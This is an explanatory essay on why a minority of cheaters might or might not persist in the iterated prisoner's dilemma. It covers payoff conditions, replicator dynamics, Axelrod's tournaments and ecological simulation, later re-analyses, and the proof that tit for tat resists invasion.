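# Why a few cheaters persist in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

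## What does it mean for cheaters to persist?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Two cooperators do better than two defectors, yet each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Biologists and social scientists use the game to model exchanges in which both sides gain from helping each other but either can take the help without returning it. In the iterated version, the same two players meet repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners that gave the game its name.

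Researchers have studied which strategies spread when whole populations play the game. Many writers conclude that a population made up mostly of cooperators who retaliate against cheating will still include a small, steady minority of cheaters. Whether they are right depends partly on how "steady" is defined.

### A single encounter

Four letters stand for the payoffs. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these numbers in the computer tournaments that made the repeated game famous.

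| Payoff to a player who... | when the other cooperates | when the other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Since defecting earns more either way, two players who both reason like this get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Any four payoffs give a prisoner's dilemma as long as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5 here), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1), and S for cooperating with a defector (0).

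Studies of the repeated game usually add a second condition, R > (T + S)/2. The standard payoffs satisfy it, since R is 3 and (T + S)/2 is 2.5. If T were 7, two players could average 3.5 a round each by taking turns exploiting each other, which is more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

P is the payoff each player gets when both defect. It stands for "punishment", which causes confusion because neither player imposes it on the other. Two players who defect out of habit, without reacting to anything, earn P in every round.

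### Repeated encounters

Repetition alone does not rescue cooperation. If both players know that there will be exactly 100 rounds, then round 100 is a single encounter and both defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the argument runs all the way back to the first round. (Real people mostly ignore this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they play long games of known length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.)

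Most theorists therefore don't fix the number of rounds. After each round, the same two players meet again with probability w, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), or ten when w is 0.9. The players then have no known last round to reason back from, and defecting now can lower a player's later payoffs if the other player reacts to it.

How the other player reacts depends on that player's strategy, a rule that fixes what to do after any history of play. Two strategies, always cooperate and always defect, ignore what the other player does. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects in every later round. Generous tit for tat plays like tit for tat but still cooperates after some defections, a quarter of them under the standard payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift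 repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S.

With w at 0.9, a pair can expect to play ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and expect 3 points a round, or 30 each. A player who always defects against tit for tat expects 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. The same defector would expect 50 points against a player who always cooperates. With w at 0.2, a pair expects only 1.25 rounds, and defecting against tit for tat scores more than cooperating with it, with an expected 5.25 points rather than 3.75.

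So a high w makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. As García and van Veelen point out, defectors invade a population that always cooperates, and uncooperative strategies can also be stable in the repeated game.

### Retaliation and costly punishment

When a tit-for-tat player answers a defection by defecting, that player retaliates, in the sense of withholding cooperation. This costs nothing in the round where it happens if the other player is going to defect anyway: defecting then earns 1 and cooperating 0. (It can cost something later, if the other player was ready to return to cooperation.)

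Costly punishment is different from defecting in return. A player gives up, say, 1 point to take 3 points from a defector, and ends the round with fewer points than a cooperator who did not punish. That cooperator is a second-order free rider, who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others. People call both costly punishment and defecting in return "hitting back", so an argument about cheaters can switch between them unnoticed. They need separate treatment because only the punisher gives up points for a sanction that benefits everyone else.

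### How shares change

To get from pairs of players to a population, modellers need a rule that turns payoffs into numbers of players. The usual one is the replicator dynamics: a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. In symbols,

x′ = x · f / F

where x is the strategy's share now, x′ its share in the next generation, f its average payoff and F the average payoff of the whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) deliberately leaves open whether the shares change through births and deaths or through people dropping one habit for another.

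In a population with 10 per cent defectors, where individuals play single encounters with randomly chosen partners, cooperators average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Defectors average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, and the whole population averages 2.89. The defectors' share of the next generation is therefore 0.1 × 4.6 / 2.89, or about 16 per cent. One generation later it is 25 per cent, and it keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

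The defectors in this example do worse as they become more common, because they have fewer cooperators to exploit. If x is their share of the population, their lead over the cooperators is 2 − x points, which is almost 2 when they are rare and almost 1 when they are nearly universal. Because the lead never reaches zero, they take over anyway. The usual argument for coexistence starts from the same shrinking lead. *The evolution of cheating in viruses* gives the general argument that cheats gain most when nearly everyone they meet is a cooperator, gain less as they meet each other more often, and so may end up coexisting with cooperators. This pattern is called negative frequency-dependent selection. It can hold cheats at a stable share only if their lead falls to zero and then turns negative as they become more common.

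A defector's lead does not shrink in every such game. In the donation game, the simplified prisoner's dilemma in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. A defector's lead is exactly c, however many defectors there are. *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria* makes a similar point about groups, where selection in the simplest case does not depend on frequency if each contribution adds the same amount to a shared good.

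An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once universal, no rare alternative can invade. Under the biologist John Maynard Smith's formal definition, the established strategy must earn more against itself than the newcomer earns against it. If the two earn the same, the established strategy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind. Always defect qualifies in a single encounter, since a defector earns 1 against another defector and a lone cooperator earns 0. Tit for tat does not qualify if always cooperate is among the alternatives. When only these two strategies are present, nobody defects and everyone earns 3 a round, so always cooperate can drift in without selection opposing it. The definition covers only small invasions, so a large group of newcomers may succeed where a few mutants would fail.

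A mixture of types can also be stable. In a stable mixed equilibrium, all types earn the same payoff, and the population returns to the mixture after a small disturbance. Chicken, a game in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, has such an equilibrium.

### The claim about cheaters

Mealey (1995), in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, made a much-discussed version of the claim about humans. She put sociopaths at 3 to 4 per cent of men and less than 1 per cent of women, and proposed that selection maintains these rates. In her account, evolution favours emotions that reliably signal a willingness to cooperate, but also individuals who fake the signal. These pressures balance, and cheating survives at a low level because its payoff depends on how common it is. A later commentary, *The sociobiology of sociopathy* (2004), summarises the idea as high levels of sociopathy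 benefiting the individual if sociopathy is rare in the population, and vice versa.

Mealey tied this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma by describing a society as a player that remembers who has cheated and retaliates more or less reliably, and cited Axelrod's work among the models of what deters cheating. The same passage lists, as separate influences on cooperation, how often defectors are punished and how much punishers lose by punishing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Construction of Sociobiological Explanations* uses Mealey's argument to illustrate a general method, in which the researcher first redescribes a kind of person as a kind of strategy. The explanation then depends on what the game implies for that strategy.

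The general claim is that when most members of a population cooperate and retaliate, selection itself keeps cheaters at a small, stable share. This is much stronger than saying that a few cheaters are always present.

### Four ways for a few cheaters to remain

If repeated surveys of a population find about 5 per cent cheating, the population may be at a stable mixed equilibrium. Cheaters and cooperators earn the same at 5 per cent, and if chance moves the share of cheaters to 2 or 10 per cent, the difference in earnings brings it back. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* describes a model that can behave this way. Passing as a cooperator has a cost d, which is lower than the cost c of really cooperating. A lone deceiver among cooperators therefore earns b − d, where b is the benefit of receiving cooperation, while the cooperators earn b − c. As deceivers become more common,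 cooperators get better at spotting them, and the deceivers lose their advantage. In the versions of the model without that feedback, deceivers appear for a time and then vanish.

The same 5 per cent could come from a mutation-selection balance, in which selection keeps removing cheaters and mutation keeps replacing them. If cheaters leave 20 per cent fewer offspring than cooperators, and mutation turns one newborn in a hundred into a cheater, then selection removes about a fifth of the cheaters in each generation. Mutation makes up for that loss when cheaters' share of the population is roughly 0.01/0.2, or 5 per cent. Cheaters in such a population always do worse than cooperators, and they would disappear if the mutations stopped.

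A long-run average can also hide a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how one might begin when new mutants can enter: tit for tat spreads, always cooperate returns under its protection, and defectors can then exploit these naive cooperators. If defectors are absent for 90 generations and average half the population over the next ten, their mean share is 5 per cent, although their actual share may almost never be near that figure.

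Finally, there may be no distinct group of cheaters. If everyone cheats on one occasion in twenty, 5 per cent of acts are cheating, the same as if 5 per cent of people cheat every time and the rest never do. Distinguishing the two requires records of the same individuals over time. Mealey, adapting a list by the psychologist David Buss, separates fixed types from individuals who all randomise, individuals who all adjust to circumstances, and individuals whose upbringing settles them into one strategy. Mealey's claim about the most extreme sociopaths requires fixed types, so evidence that most people cheat occasionally does not bear on it.

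### The rarity test

A stable mixed equilibrium differs from a mutation-selection balance or a cycle in how earnings change with the cheaters' share. Cheaters must earn more than cooperators below the equilibrium share, the same at it, and less above it, so testing for one requires observations on both sides of the supposed equilibrium. A mutation-selection balance fails this test because cheaters earn less than cooperators even when they are very rare. In a cycle, the cheaters' share alone does not determine whether they spread, since cheaters at 5 per cent may be increasing when the other 95 per cent always cooperate and decreasing when the others play tit for tat.

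Population size can also mislead. *Equilibria and oscillations in cheat–cooperator dynamics* distinguishes cheats whose growth depends on the proportion of cooperators from those whose growth depends on the number of cooperators. In the second case, cheats can have an advantage in a dense population but not in a sparse one with the same proportion of cooperators, so a fair test has to hold density constant or measure its effect.

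Long coexistence alone does not prove that cheaters and cooperators are in a stable equilibrium. In the laboratory cultures of *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, cheating and social types still coexisted in all low-relatedness lines after 31 transfers, and in all but one after 41. The researchers did not treat this as proof of stability. They checked whether the two types were helping each other, and rejected that explanation because the yield of the mixed cultures fell between the yields of the two types grown separately, rather than exceeding both. They then tested whether the cheaters' success depended on their frequency.

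The cheaters' share can even settle at a constant value with nothing holding it there. *Putting theory to the test* found this in a model of bacteria that cooperate only when a chemical signal indicates that enough others are present. Cooperating slows growth, so cheaters spread. As they do, cooperators become too sparse to set off the response, and their growth is hardly slowed any more. Both types then have nearly the same growth rate while the population collapses. The cheaters' share levels off because their growth advantage has fallen to zero, but the advantage doesn't turn negative, so nothing would reverse a chance rise in their share.

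Equal earnings can also mark a tipping point. If cheaters earn less than cooperators when their share of the population is below some level and more when it is above, the two types earn the same at that level. But no population stays there for long, because a slight fall in the cheaters' share leads to their extinction and a slight rise lets them take over.

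## What happened to defectors in Axelrod's tournaments and simulations?

Axelrod's computer tournaments are the best-known evidence that cooperation can thrive among self-interested players, and people also cite them to argue that a few cheaters will always remain. Axelrod ran two tournaments, then used the scores from the second to simulate how its entries would spread or shrink over a thousand generations. The simulation bears more directly on whether defectors persist because it let the mix of opponents change, while a tournament shows only how many points an entry earns against a fixed set of opponents.

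### The two tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported the first tournament, whose 14 entrants were mostly experts in game theory. Each submitted a program that chose to cooperate or defect on every move and could use the full history of the game so far. Every program played 200 moves against each of the others, against a copy of itself, and against a rule that cooperated or defected at random. With the standard payoffs, two programs that always cooperated with each other earned 600 points each, and two that always defected earned 200. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504.5 points.

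Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, called a rule "nice" if it was never the first to defect. For the first tournament, he also counted rules that defected first only in the last few moves. The eight nice rules in that tournament took the top eight places, with average scores between 472 and 504, and no other rule averaged more than 401.

A game between tit for tat and a rule called JOSS shows how the others lost points. JOSS played like tit for tat, except that one time in ten it defected after the other player had cooperated. It did this on the sixth move, tit for tat defected in reply, and the two then took turns defecting. After JOSS made another unprovoked defection on move 25, both sides defected on every move for the rest of the game. JOSS won 241 to 236, but each side would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

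*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a second tournament, which tit for tat won again. It drew 62 entries from six countries. The entrants included computer hobbyists as well as academics, and all of them had Axelrod's analysis of the first round. They no longer knew when a game would end. Each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which makes the continuation probability w about 0.997, and the five game lengths Axelrod drew averaged 151 moves.

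| | First tournament | Second tournament |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entries, besides the random rule | 14 | 62 |
| Points for cooperating throughout | 600 | 453 |
| Tit for tat's average | 504.5 (1st) | 434.7 (1st) |
| Best average for a rule that was not nice | 400.7 (9th) | 425.5 (8th) |
| Random rule's average | 276.3 (15th) | 237.2 (62nd) |

Some rules entered in the second round were designed to exploit lenient opponents. TESTER defected on the first move to test the other player's response. If the other player ever retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played tit for tat. Otherwise it soon began defecting on every second move. This worked well against tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Tit for two tats would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came 24th in the second, where Maynard Smith submitted it. TESTER came 46th, because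 it lost more against rules that retaliated at once than it gained from lenient ones.

Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to three features. It is nice, so it starts no quarrels. It retaliates against every defection, so exploiting it doesn't pay. It also forgives after a single retaliation, which lets cooperation resume. (The book later adds a fourth, that other players can easily recognise what it is doing.)

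### The ecological simulation

In a tournament, each entry is present once, however badly it scores. Axelrod's simulation instead treated the entries as types of animal in a large population, where each type had offspring in proportion to its points. All 63 rules, including the random one, started with equal shares of about 1.6 per cent.

For each new generation, Axelrod calculated every rule's average score against the current population, giving more weight to results against common rules. He then updated each rule's share of the population using the replicator dynamics, with tournament points as payoffs. In the first step, the average score was about 390 points. Tit for tat scored 434.7, so its share rose from 1.6 to about 1.8 per cent. The last-placed rule scored 220.5, and its share fell to about 0.9 per cent.

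The programs did not play any new games, since the table of tournament scores already held the result of every pairing. Axelrod called the simulation ecological rather than evolutionary because no new rules entered, whereas an evolutionary simulation would have allowed mutations.

The eleven lowest-ranking rules fell to half their original size within five generations. By generation 50, the bottom third of the field had almost disappeared and most of the middle third was shrinking, while the top third was still growing. Nearly all of the worst rules were ones that defected first. (Multiplying a share by a positive score never brings it to exactly zero, so an "extinct" rule in this kind of simulation is one whose share has become negligible.)

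### The rise and fall of HARRINGTON

HARRINGTON, named after its author, Paul Harrington, did much better than the other exploitative rules. It came eighth in the second tournament and was the only rule in the top fifteen that was not nice. It played a version of tit for tat until move 37, on which it always defected. After that it defected at random, more and more often, unless the other player defected immediately after one of these defections, in which case it stopped defecting at random.

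For about 200 generations, HARRINGTON's share of the population grew alongside those of tit for tat and the other successful nice rules. It then began to fall behind as the rules it exploited died out, and by generation 1,000 it had died out too.

In the score table, HARRINGTON scored more than 500 points a game against tit for two tats, well above the 453 that two cooperators each score together, while tit for two tats scored fewer than 400. Results like that helped HARRINGTON's share of the population grow and the shares of the rules it exploited shrink. But HARRINGTON scored less than 453 against both tit for tat and its own copies. As rules that scored 453 with one another filled the population, HARRINGTON's average fell below theirs.

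However, HARRINGTON earned slightly more than 453 points against each of two retaliators, the nice rules that had come fourth and fifth. In a population consisting only of either rule, a few copies of HARRINGTON would have started to spread. Its extinction therefore depended on which nice rules were common, and tit for tat was the most common.

The same rise and fall appears in a much simpler population that starts with equal shares of tit for tat, always cooperate and always defect. The expected scores are the ones given earlier for w at 0.9. In addition, two defectors expect 10 points each, and against a defector tit for tat expects 9 and always cooperate gets nothing. Applying the replicator dynamics gives these shares:

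| Generation | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit for tat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 41% | 20% | 39% |
| 10 | 21% | 13% | 66% |
| 18 | 1% | 14% | 85% |

The defectors gain ground for four generations, while there are still plenty of unconditional cooperators to exploit, and then decline without settling at a low level. They are still dying out in generation 18, when they make up 1 per cent of a population of cooperators, so someone looking at that generation alone could wrongly conclude that a few defectors persist.

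### Did tit for tat take over?

The fate of the other nice rules is less clear from the published accounts. *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a 1981 article by Axelrod and Hamilton, reported that tit for tat eventually displaced all the other rules and went to fixation (reached 100 per cent). The revised version in the later book of the same title says that tit for tat "gradually displaces all other strategies".

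This can't be right if the simulation worked as Axelrod described. Two nice rules never defect against each other, so each earns R on every move, or 453 points a game. Once the rules that defect first have died out, every remaining rule has the same average score, and the shares stop changing. In the three-strategy example, tit for tat levels off at about 86 per cent and always cooperate at about 14 per cent.

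The published run did not come close to fixation. Axelrod's graph ends at generation 1,000, and the highest value marked on its scale is 14 per cent. Tit for tat was the most common rule by then, so at most roughly a seventh of the population was playing it. Axelrod adds that it was still growing faster than any other rule. Some growth is possible while traces of the non-nice rules remain, but it must fade as they disappear. In a finite population, chance alone would eventually leave a single rule, but with equal scores each rule's probability of being the survivor equals its current share, which for tit for tat would have been about one in seven.

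The exploiters' shares were still shrinking towards zero. The rules that replaced them behaved identically towards one another but differed in how they would treat a defector. If some rarely retaliated, selection was no longer removing them. A new exploitative rule might have done well against such a mixture, but the simulation had no way of introducing one.

### Exploiters whose victims do not run out

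HARRINGTON declined because its success eliminated the rules it exploited. Two of Axelrod's other exercises held the opponents fixed, and exploitative rules came out ahead in both.

Axelrod first constructed six hypothetical tournaments. He had found that a rule's scores against just five of the entries predicted its overall result very well, so he recalculated the standings five times, each time making a different one of those entries five times as influential. The sixth version magnified the part of the results that the five entries didn't explain. Tit for tat won every version except the one that gave extra weight to REVISED STATE TRANSITION, an entry that estimated how its opponent was likely to respond and chose its moves accordingly. The winner there was a rule by Robert Leyland that had come only 49th in the real tournament. It began by cooperating and then tested how much it could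 get away with, which earned it 90 points more than tit for tat against REVISED STATE TRANSITION.

The second was a search for rules that nobody had thought of submitting. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds solutions by copying, mixing and mutating the better ones. Each rule based its move on the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a string of 64 letters can specify whether to cooperate or defect after each. Six more letters supplied an imaginary history for the opening moves. Axelrod started with 20 random strings and had each play 151-move games against eight programs chosen to represent the second tournament. Higher-scoring strings produced more offspring. Each of the 40 runs lasted 50 generations.

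Most of the rules that evolved resembled tit for tat, but in 11 of the 40 runs the typical rule scored substantially more than tit for tat did against the same eight opponents. These rules defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, then used the other player's response to determine whether they could exploit it. If they could not, they returned to cooperation. Most of their advantage came from exploiting one of the eight opponents. Axelrod pointed out that in an ecological simulation such rules would undermine their own success, because the opponent they exploited would become rarer.

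Axelrod also ran a version in which the evolving rules played one another. Cooperation fell at first, because few of the random rules responded to what their opponents did, and defecting is the best reply to an unresponsive player. After ten or twenty generations, rules that reciprocated cooperation began to spread, and average scores rose. Mutation kept producing new rules, so defectors could reappear after selection had removed them. But the rise in average scores doesn't show whether a minority of defectors persisted, because scores could have risen either way.

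These results suggest that exploiters can last if they have a steady supply of victims. Axelrod's fixed tournaments provided one by giving the victims the same weight however badly they scored. A natural population would need some other source of victims.

### Criticism and re-runs

The main criticism of the tournaments concerns whether tit for tat deserved to win. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the scores from the first tournament. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, advanced the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for tat won 11.0 per cent of the time, compared with 30.0 per cent for an entry by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi and 24.8 per cent for one by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport, who also co-wrote the reanalysis. Tit for tat comes last if programs are ranked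 by games won instead of points, because it can never outscore its opponent. Rapoport and colleagues also argue that different payoff values could have produced a different winner.

The eight nice rules together won 99.7 per cent of the reanalysed tournaments, but this figure does not settle how defectors fared, because the two most successful rules were nice only in Axelrod's relaxed sense. Each scored 600 points against tit for tat, which scored 595. These totals would result if both sides cooperated for 198 moves, earning 594 points each, and tit for tat's opponent then defected on the last two, adding 5 and 1 points while tit for tat added 0 and 1.

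Such a late defector would also have done well in an ecological simulation based on the first tournament's scores. It earns 596 points against a copy of itself. If late defectors make up a share x of a population and tit for tat makes up the rest, tit for tat averages 600 − 5x and the late defectors average 600 − 4x. The late defectors score higher whenever x is above zero, so they would slowly take over the whole population. This happens because players know which round is the last, and Axelrod removed that problem from the second tournament by hiding the length of the games. The disappearance of defectors in the published simulation therefore depends on players not knowing when the game will end.

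Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, revived the surviving Fortran code for all 63 rules and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the repetitions. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of tit for tat, won 31 per cent. HARRINGTON rose from eighth place to fifth on average score and won 2.3 per cent, so its original result was not a fluke.

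Programs in the new runs cooperated on 75 per cent of moves overall. The bottom 14 per cent of the ranking was the only part where most programs cooperated less than half the time. Even HARRINGTON cooperated on 80 per cent of its moves. Most of the exploiters in these tournaments cheated only occasionally, unlike the strategy that always defects.

Tit for tat lost its lead when Knight and colleagues gave each intended move a 1 per cent chance of being reversed. It dropped to 28th among the original entries, and a rule that had come 47th in 1980 took first place. Rules that cooperated somewhat less than their opponents tended to do better with these errors. Axelrod had rerun the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance of misperceiving the other player's last move, and tit for tat won that version.

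A larger field had a similar effect. In an error-free tournament of 272 rules, tit for tat came 57th. Most of the leaders had been trained for the game by computer. They cooperated with one another and appeared to exploit weaker entries. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of a study of 195 strategies, likewise lists being "slightly envious" among winners' traits.

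These rankings do not show that exploiters persist. Knight and colleagues ran round robins, in which weak entries stay in for every match, and did not simulate changes in each strategy's share of the population. Their results therefore include no surviving share of defectors to compare with Axelrod's. HARRINGTON also ranked well, placing eighth in the original tournament, but it was extinct within a thousand generations of Axelrod's simulation.

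### A stable minority that did not appear

In Axelrod's ecological simulation, the most successful exploiter went extinct. A stable mixed equilibrium with a small share of exploiters was possible, but nothing in the published account indicates that the simulation reached one. For this set of rules, the simulation is therefore evidence against the claim people cite it to support, that a few cheaters persist.

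The simulation was only one run, from one starting mixture, of programs that people wrote with one another's entries in mind. Its design also ruled out other ways cheaters might survive. There was no mutation, so defectors could not persist through mutation-selection balance or return in cycles. Programs saw every move correctly and gave up no points to do it, so cheats could not benefit from being hard to detect. Programs also had no option of costly punishment, which Axelrod took up separately in a 1986 model of social norms. The payoffs always followed the order T > R > P > S, whereas the best-known examples of stable coexistence come from games with a different order.

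According to Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, he got the idea for his tournaments from computer chess tournaments and wanted to find out which strategy would do best. He was not trying to measure how many cheaters a society should expect. He later analyzed mathematically whether reciprocators could get started among egoists and then resist invasion by mutants.

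## Do defectors gain from being rare when others retaliate?

The simplest population that could hold a lasting minority of defectors contains only tit for tat and always defect. If partners are chosen at random, the payoffs are standard and w is 0.9, rare defectors earn less than the retaliators around them, and the gap widens as they become rarer. The popular claim that defectors earn more than retaliators once they are rare enough is therefore false for this population.

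### What each pairing earns

The first round always takes place, the second takes place with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on. A pair therefore expects to play 1/(1 − w) rounds, which is ten when w = 0.9. Of these, w/(1 − w), or nine, come after the first. The totals used earlier follow from these numbers.

| Player's strategy | Partner's strategy | Expected total | With w at 0.9 |
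| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit for tat | Tit for tat | R/(1 − w) | 30 |
| Always defect | Tit for tat | T + wP/(1 − w) | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Tit for tat | Always defect | S + wP/(1 − w) | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Always defect | Always defect | P/(1 − w) | 10 |

Over the whole game, the better strategy depends on the partner. Against tit for tat, tit for tat earns 30 and always defect earns 14. Against always defect, always defect earns 10 and tit for tat earns 9. *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) derives the same four expressions and classifies the result as a coordination game, in which each strategy is the best reply to itself.

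### The threshold at one in seventeen

If x is tit for tat's share of the population, the average earnings are:

- tit for tat: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x
- always defect: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x

These are equal when 17x = 1, which makes x equal to 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Everyone then earns about 10.2 points, but this is a tipping point, above which tit for tat keeps spreading and below which it keeps declining. Applying the replicator dynamics from a starting point on either side gives these shares of defectors:

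| Generation | Starting with 90% defectors | Starting with 96% defectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 5 | 85% | 96.6% |
| 10 | 69% | 97.3% |
| 15 | 18% | 98.0% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 98.6% |

In the first population, the defectors decline very slowly at first, because the two strategies earn almost the same, and then faster. If y is the defectors' share of the population, they earn 16 − 17y points less than the retaliators. The gap is 7.5 points when defectors make up half the population, 14.3 at 10 per cent and 15.8 at 1 per cent. This is positive frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does better the more common it is. It drives one type out, whereas the popular claim requires selection that favours cheaters when they are rare.

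The figure of 6 per cent is the share of retaliators, not cheaters, in a population where 94 per cent defect. Once tit for tat is established, selection favours defectors only if they make up more than 94 per cent of the population.

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, describe the same two stable outcomes and note that the starting mixture can determine which one occurs. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) describes a similar boundary in a variant of the game with more strategies. In that variant, the range of starting mixtures that lead to universal defection shrinks towards nothing as the model allows longer strategies and gives future rounds more weight.

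### Why rarity does not help

The intuition behind the popular claim is partly right, since rare defectors do find more victims. Their earnings rise from 10 points when everybody defects to 14 when everybody else plays tit for tat. But when a retaliating partner replaces a defecting one, a retaliator gains 21 points, while a defector gains only 4. The retaliator now earns 3 points instead of 0 in the first round, and 3 instead of 1 in each of the nine later rounds.

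In a single encounter, meeting a cooperator instead of a defector is worth 4 points to a defector and 3 to a cooperator, which is why the defectors in the earlier single-encounter example had their largest lead when they were rare. If cooperators play tit for tat, repetition raises the cooperator's gain by 18 points, to 21, but leaves the defector's at 4, because a defector can exploit each tit-for-tat partner only once. If cooperators always cooperated, the defector's gain would be 40 points.

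The philosopher J. L. Mackie made a similar argument in *The Law of the Jungle* (1978), an article about the three types of animal in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Suckers help everyone, cheats help no one, and grudgers help others but refuse anyone who has cheated them before. Mackie argued that if a population starts with more than a critical proportion of grudgers, the cheats wipe out the suckers and then die out themselves, much as HARRINGTON did in Axelrod's simulation.

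A defector who could leave after the first round and find a new victim would escape retaliation and collect 5 points each time. Axelrod and Hamilton argued that retaliation works only if defectors cannot disappear into an anonymous crowd. They noted that the small fish and crustaceans that clean parasites off larger fish live on coasts and reefs, where animals keep to fixed home ranges, and seemed to be unknown in the open sea.

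Anonymity does not produce a stable minority of cheats in this two-strategy game either. When partners rarely meet again, w is low, and if it is below 1/2, always defect earns more than tit for tat whatever the mixture, so defectors take over completely. Below 1/3, their lead is larger when they are rare, as the intuition suggests, but they still lead when they are common, so they keep spreading.

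No value of w gives a stable mixture of the two strategies. A stable mixture requires each strategy to earn more than the other when rare, but a lone retaliator among defectors never earns more than they do. It gets S in the first round, while the defectors around it get P, and the same as they do in every later round.

### The proof that tit for tat can resist invasion

Always defect is only one possible invader. Another might defect every third round, or start defecting after a long spell of cooperation. Axelrod and Hamilton proved that if w, the probability of another round, is high enough, no strategy can earn more against tit for tat than tit for tat earns against itself.

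The proof relies on the fact that tit for tat's next move depends only on the other player's last one. Because the chance of another round is also always w, a challenger faces only two situations. Either tit for tat is about to cooperate, because the game has just begun or the challenger has just cooperated, or it is about to defect, because the challenger has just defected. A move that is best in one of these situations is best every time that situation returns.

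If the challenger's best first move is to cooperate, it faces the same situation in the next round, so cooperating is best in every round. It then earns exactly what tit for tat earns and has no advantage.

If a challenger's best first move against tit for tat is to defect, tit for tat will defect in the next round. If the challenger's best response is to defect again, it faces the same choice in every later round and so always defects. If its best response is to cooperate, tit for tat will cooperate next, as it did in the first round, so the challenger defects again and keeps alternating. So if neither always defecting nor alternating can beat tit for tat, no other strategy can.

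Always defect has no advantage if

T + wP/(1 − w) ≤ R/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 for the standard payoffs.

The alternating strategy earns T, S, T, S and so on, for an expected total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). It has no advantage if

(T + wS)/(1 − w²) ≤ R/(1 − w)

Since 1 − w² = (1 − w)(1 + w), this reduces to T + wS ≤ R(1 + w), and then to w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

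Tit for tat needs both conditions, so under the standard payoffs w must be at least 2/3, which means an average of at least three rounds. Between 1/2 and 2/3, it can resist a player who always defects but not one who alternates. With w at 0.6, for example, tit for tat earns 7.5 points against itself, while always defecting earns 6.5 against tit for tat and alternating earns 7.8. With w at 0.9, alternating earns 26.3 points, compared with tit for tat's 30.

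The first condition applies to more than tit for tat. Any strategy that ever cooperates first gives always defect one payoff of T, and retaliation cannot push a persistent defector below P. Grim trigger retaliates forever, which removes the problem with alternation, but it too needs w to be at least 1/2. Retaliation makes cheating unprofitable only if enough rounds remain to withhold cooperation. Axelrod used this to explain why opposing soldiers on the Western Front in the First World War often refrained from shooting to kill. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so if one side broke the tacit truce, the other could retaliate against the men responsible.

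The proof shows that no newcomer can earn more than tit for tat, but a newcomer can earn the same. Always cooperate does, so it can still drift in, and later disputes about the stability of cooperation start from this possibility. The proof does rule out a minority of exploiters profiting from a population of tit for tat, because when w is above 2/3, any strategy that ever defects first earns less than the retaliators around it while it is rare.

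### How retaliators get started

Always defect is stable too, whatever the value of w. If everyone else always defects, a newcomer who cooperates gets 0 instead of 1 and never recovers the loss. A population could therefore remain entirely uncooperative even though everyone would earn three times as much if they all played tit for tat.

When w is 0.9, a lone retaliator earns only slightly less than the defectors around it, 9 points to their 10, and the whole difference comes from the first round. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) models games that last forever, with future rounds counting as much as the present one. A first-round loss then makes no difference, and universal defection is no longer stable. In games of finite expected length, retaliators need to meet one another more often than they would by chance to overcome this loss.

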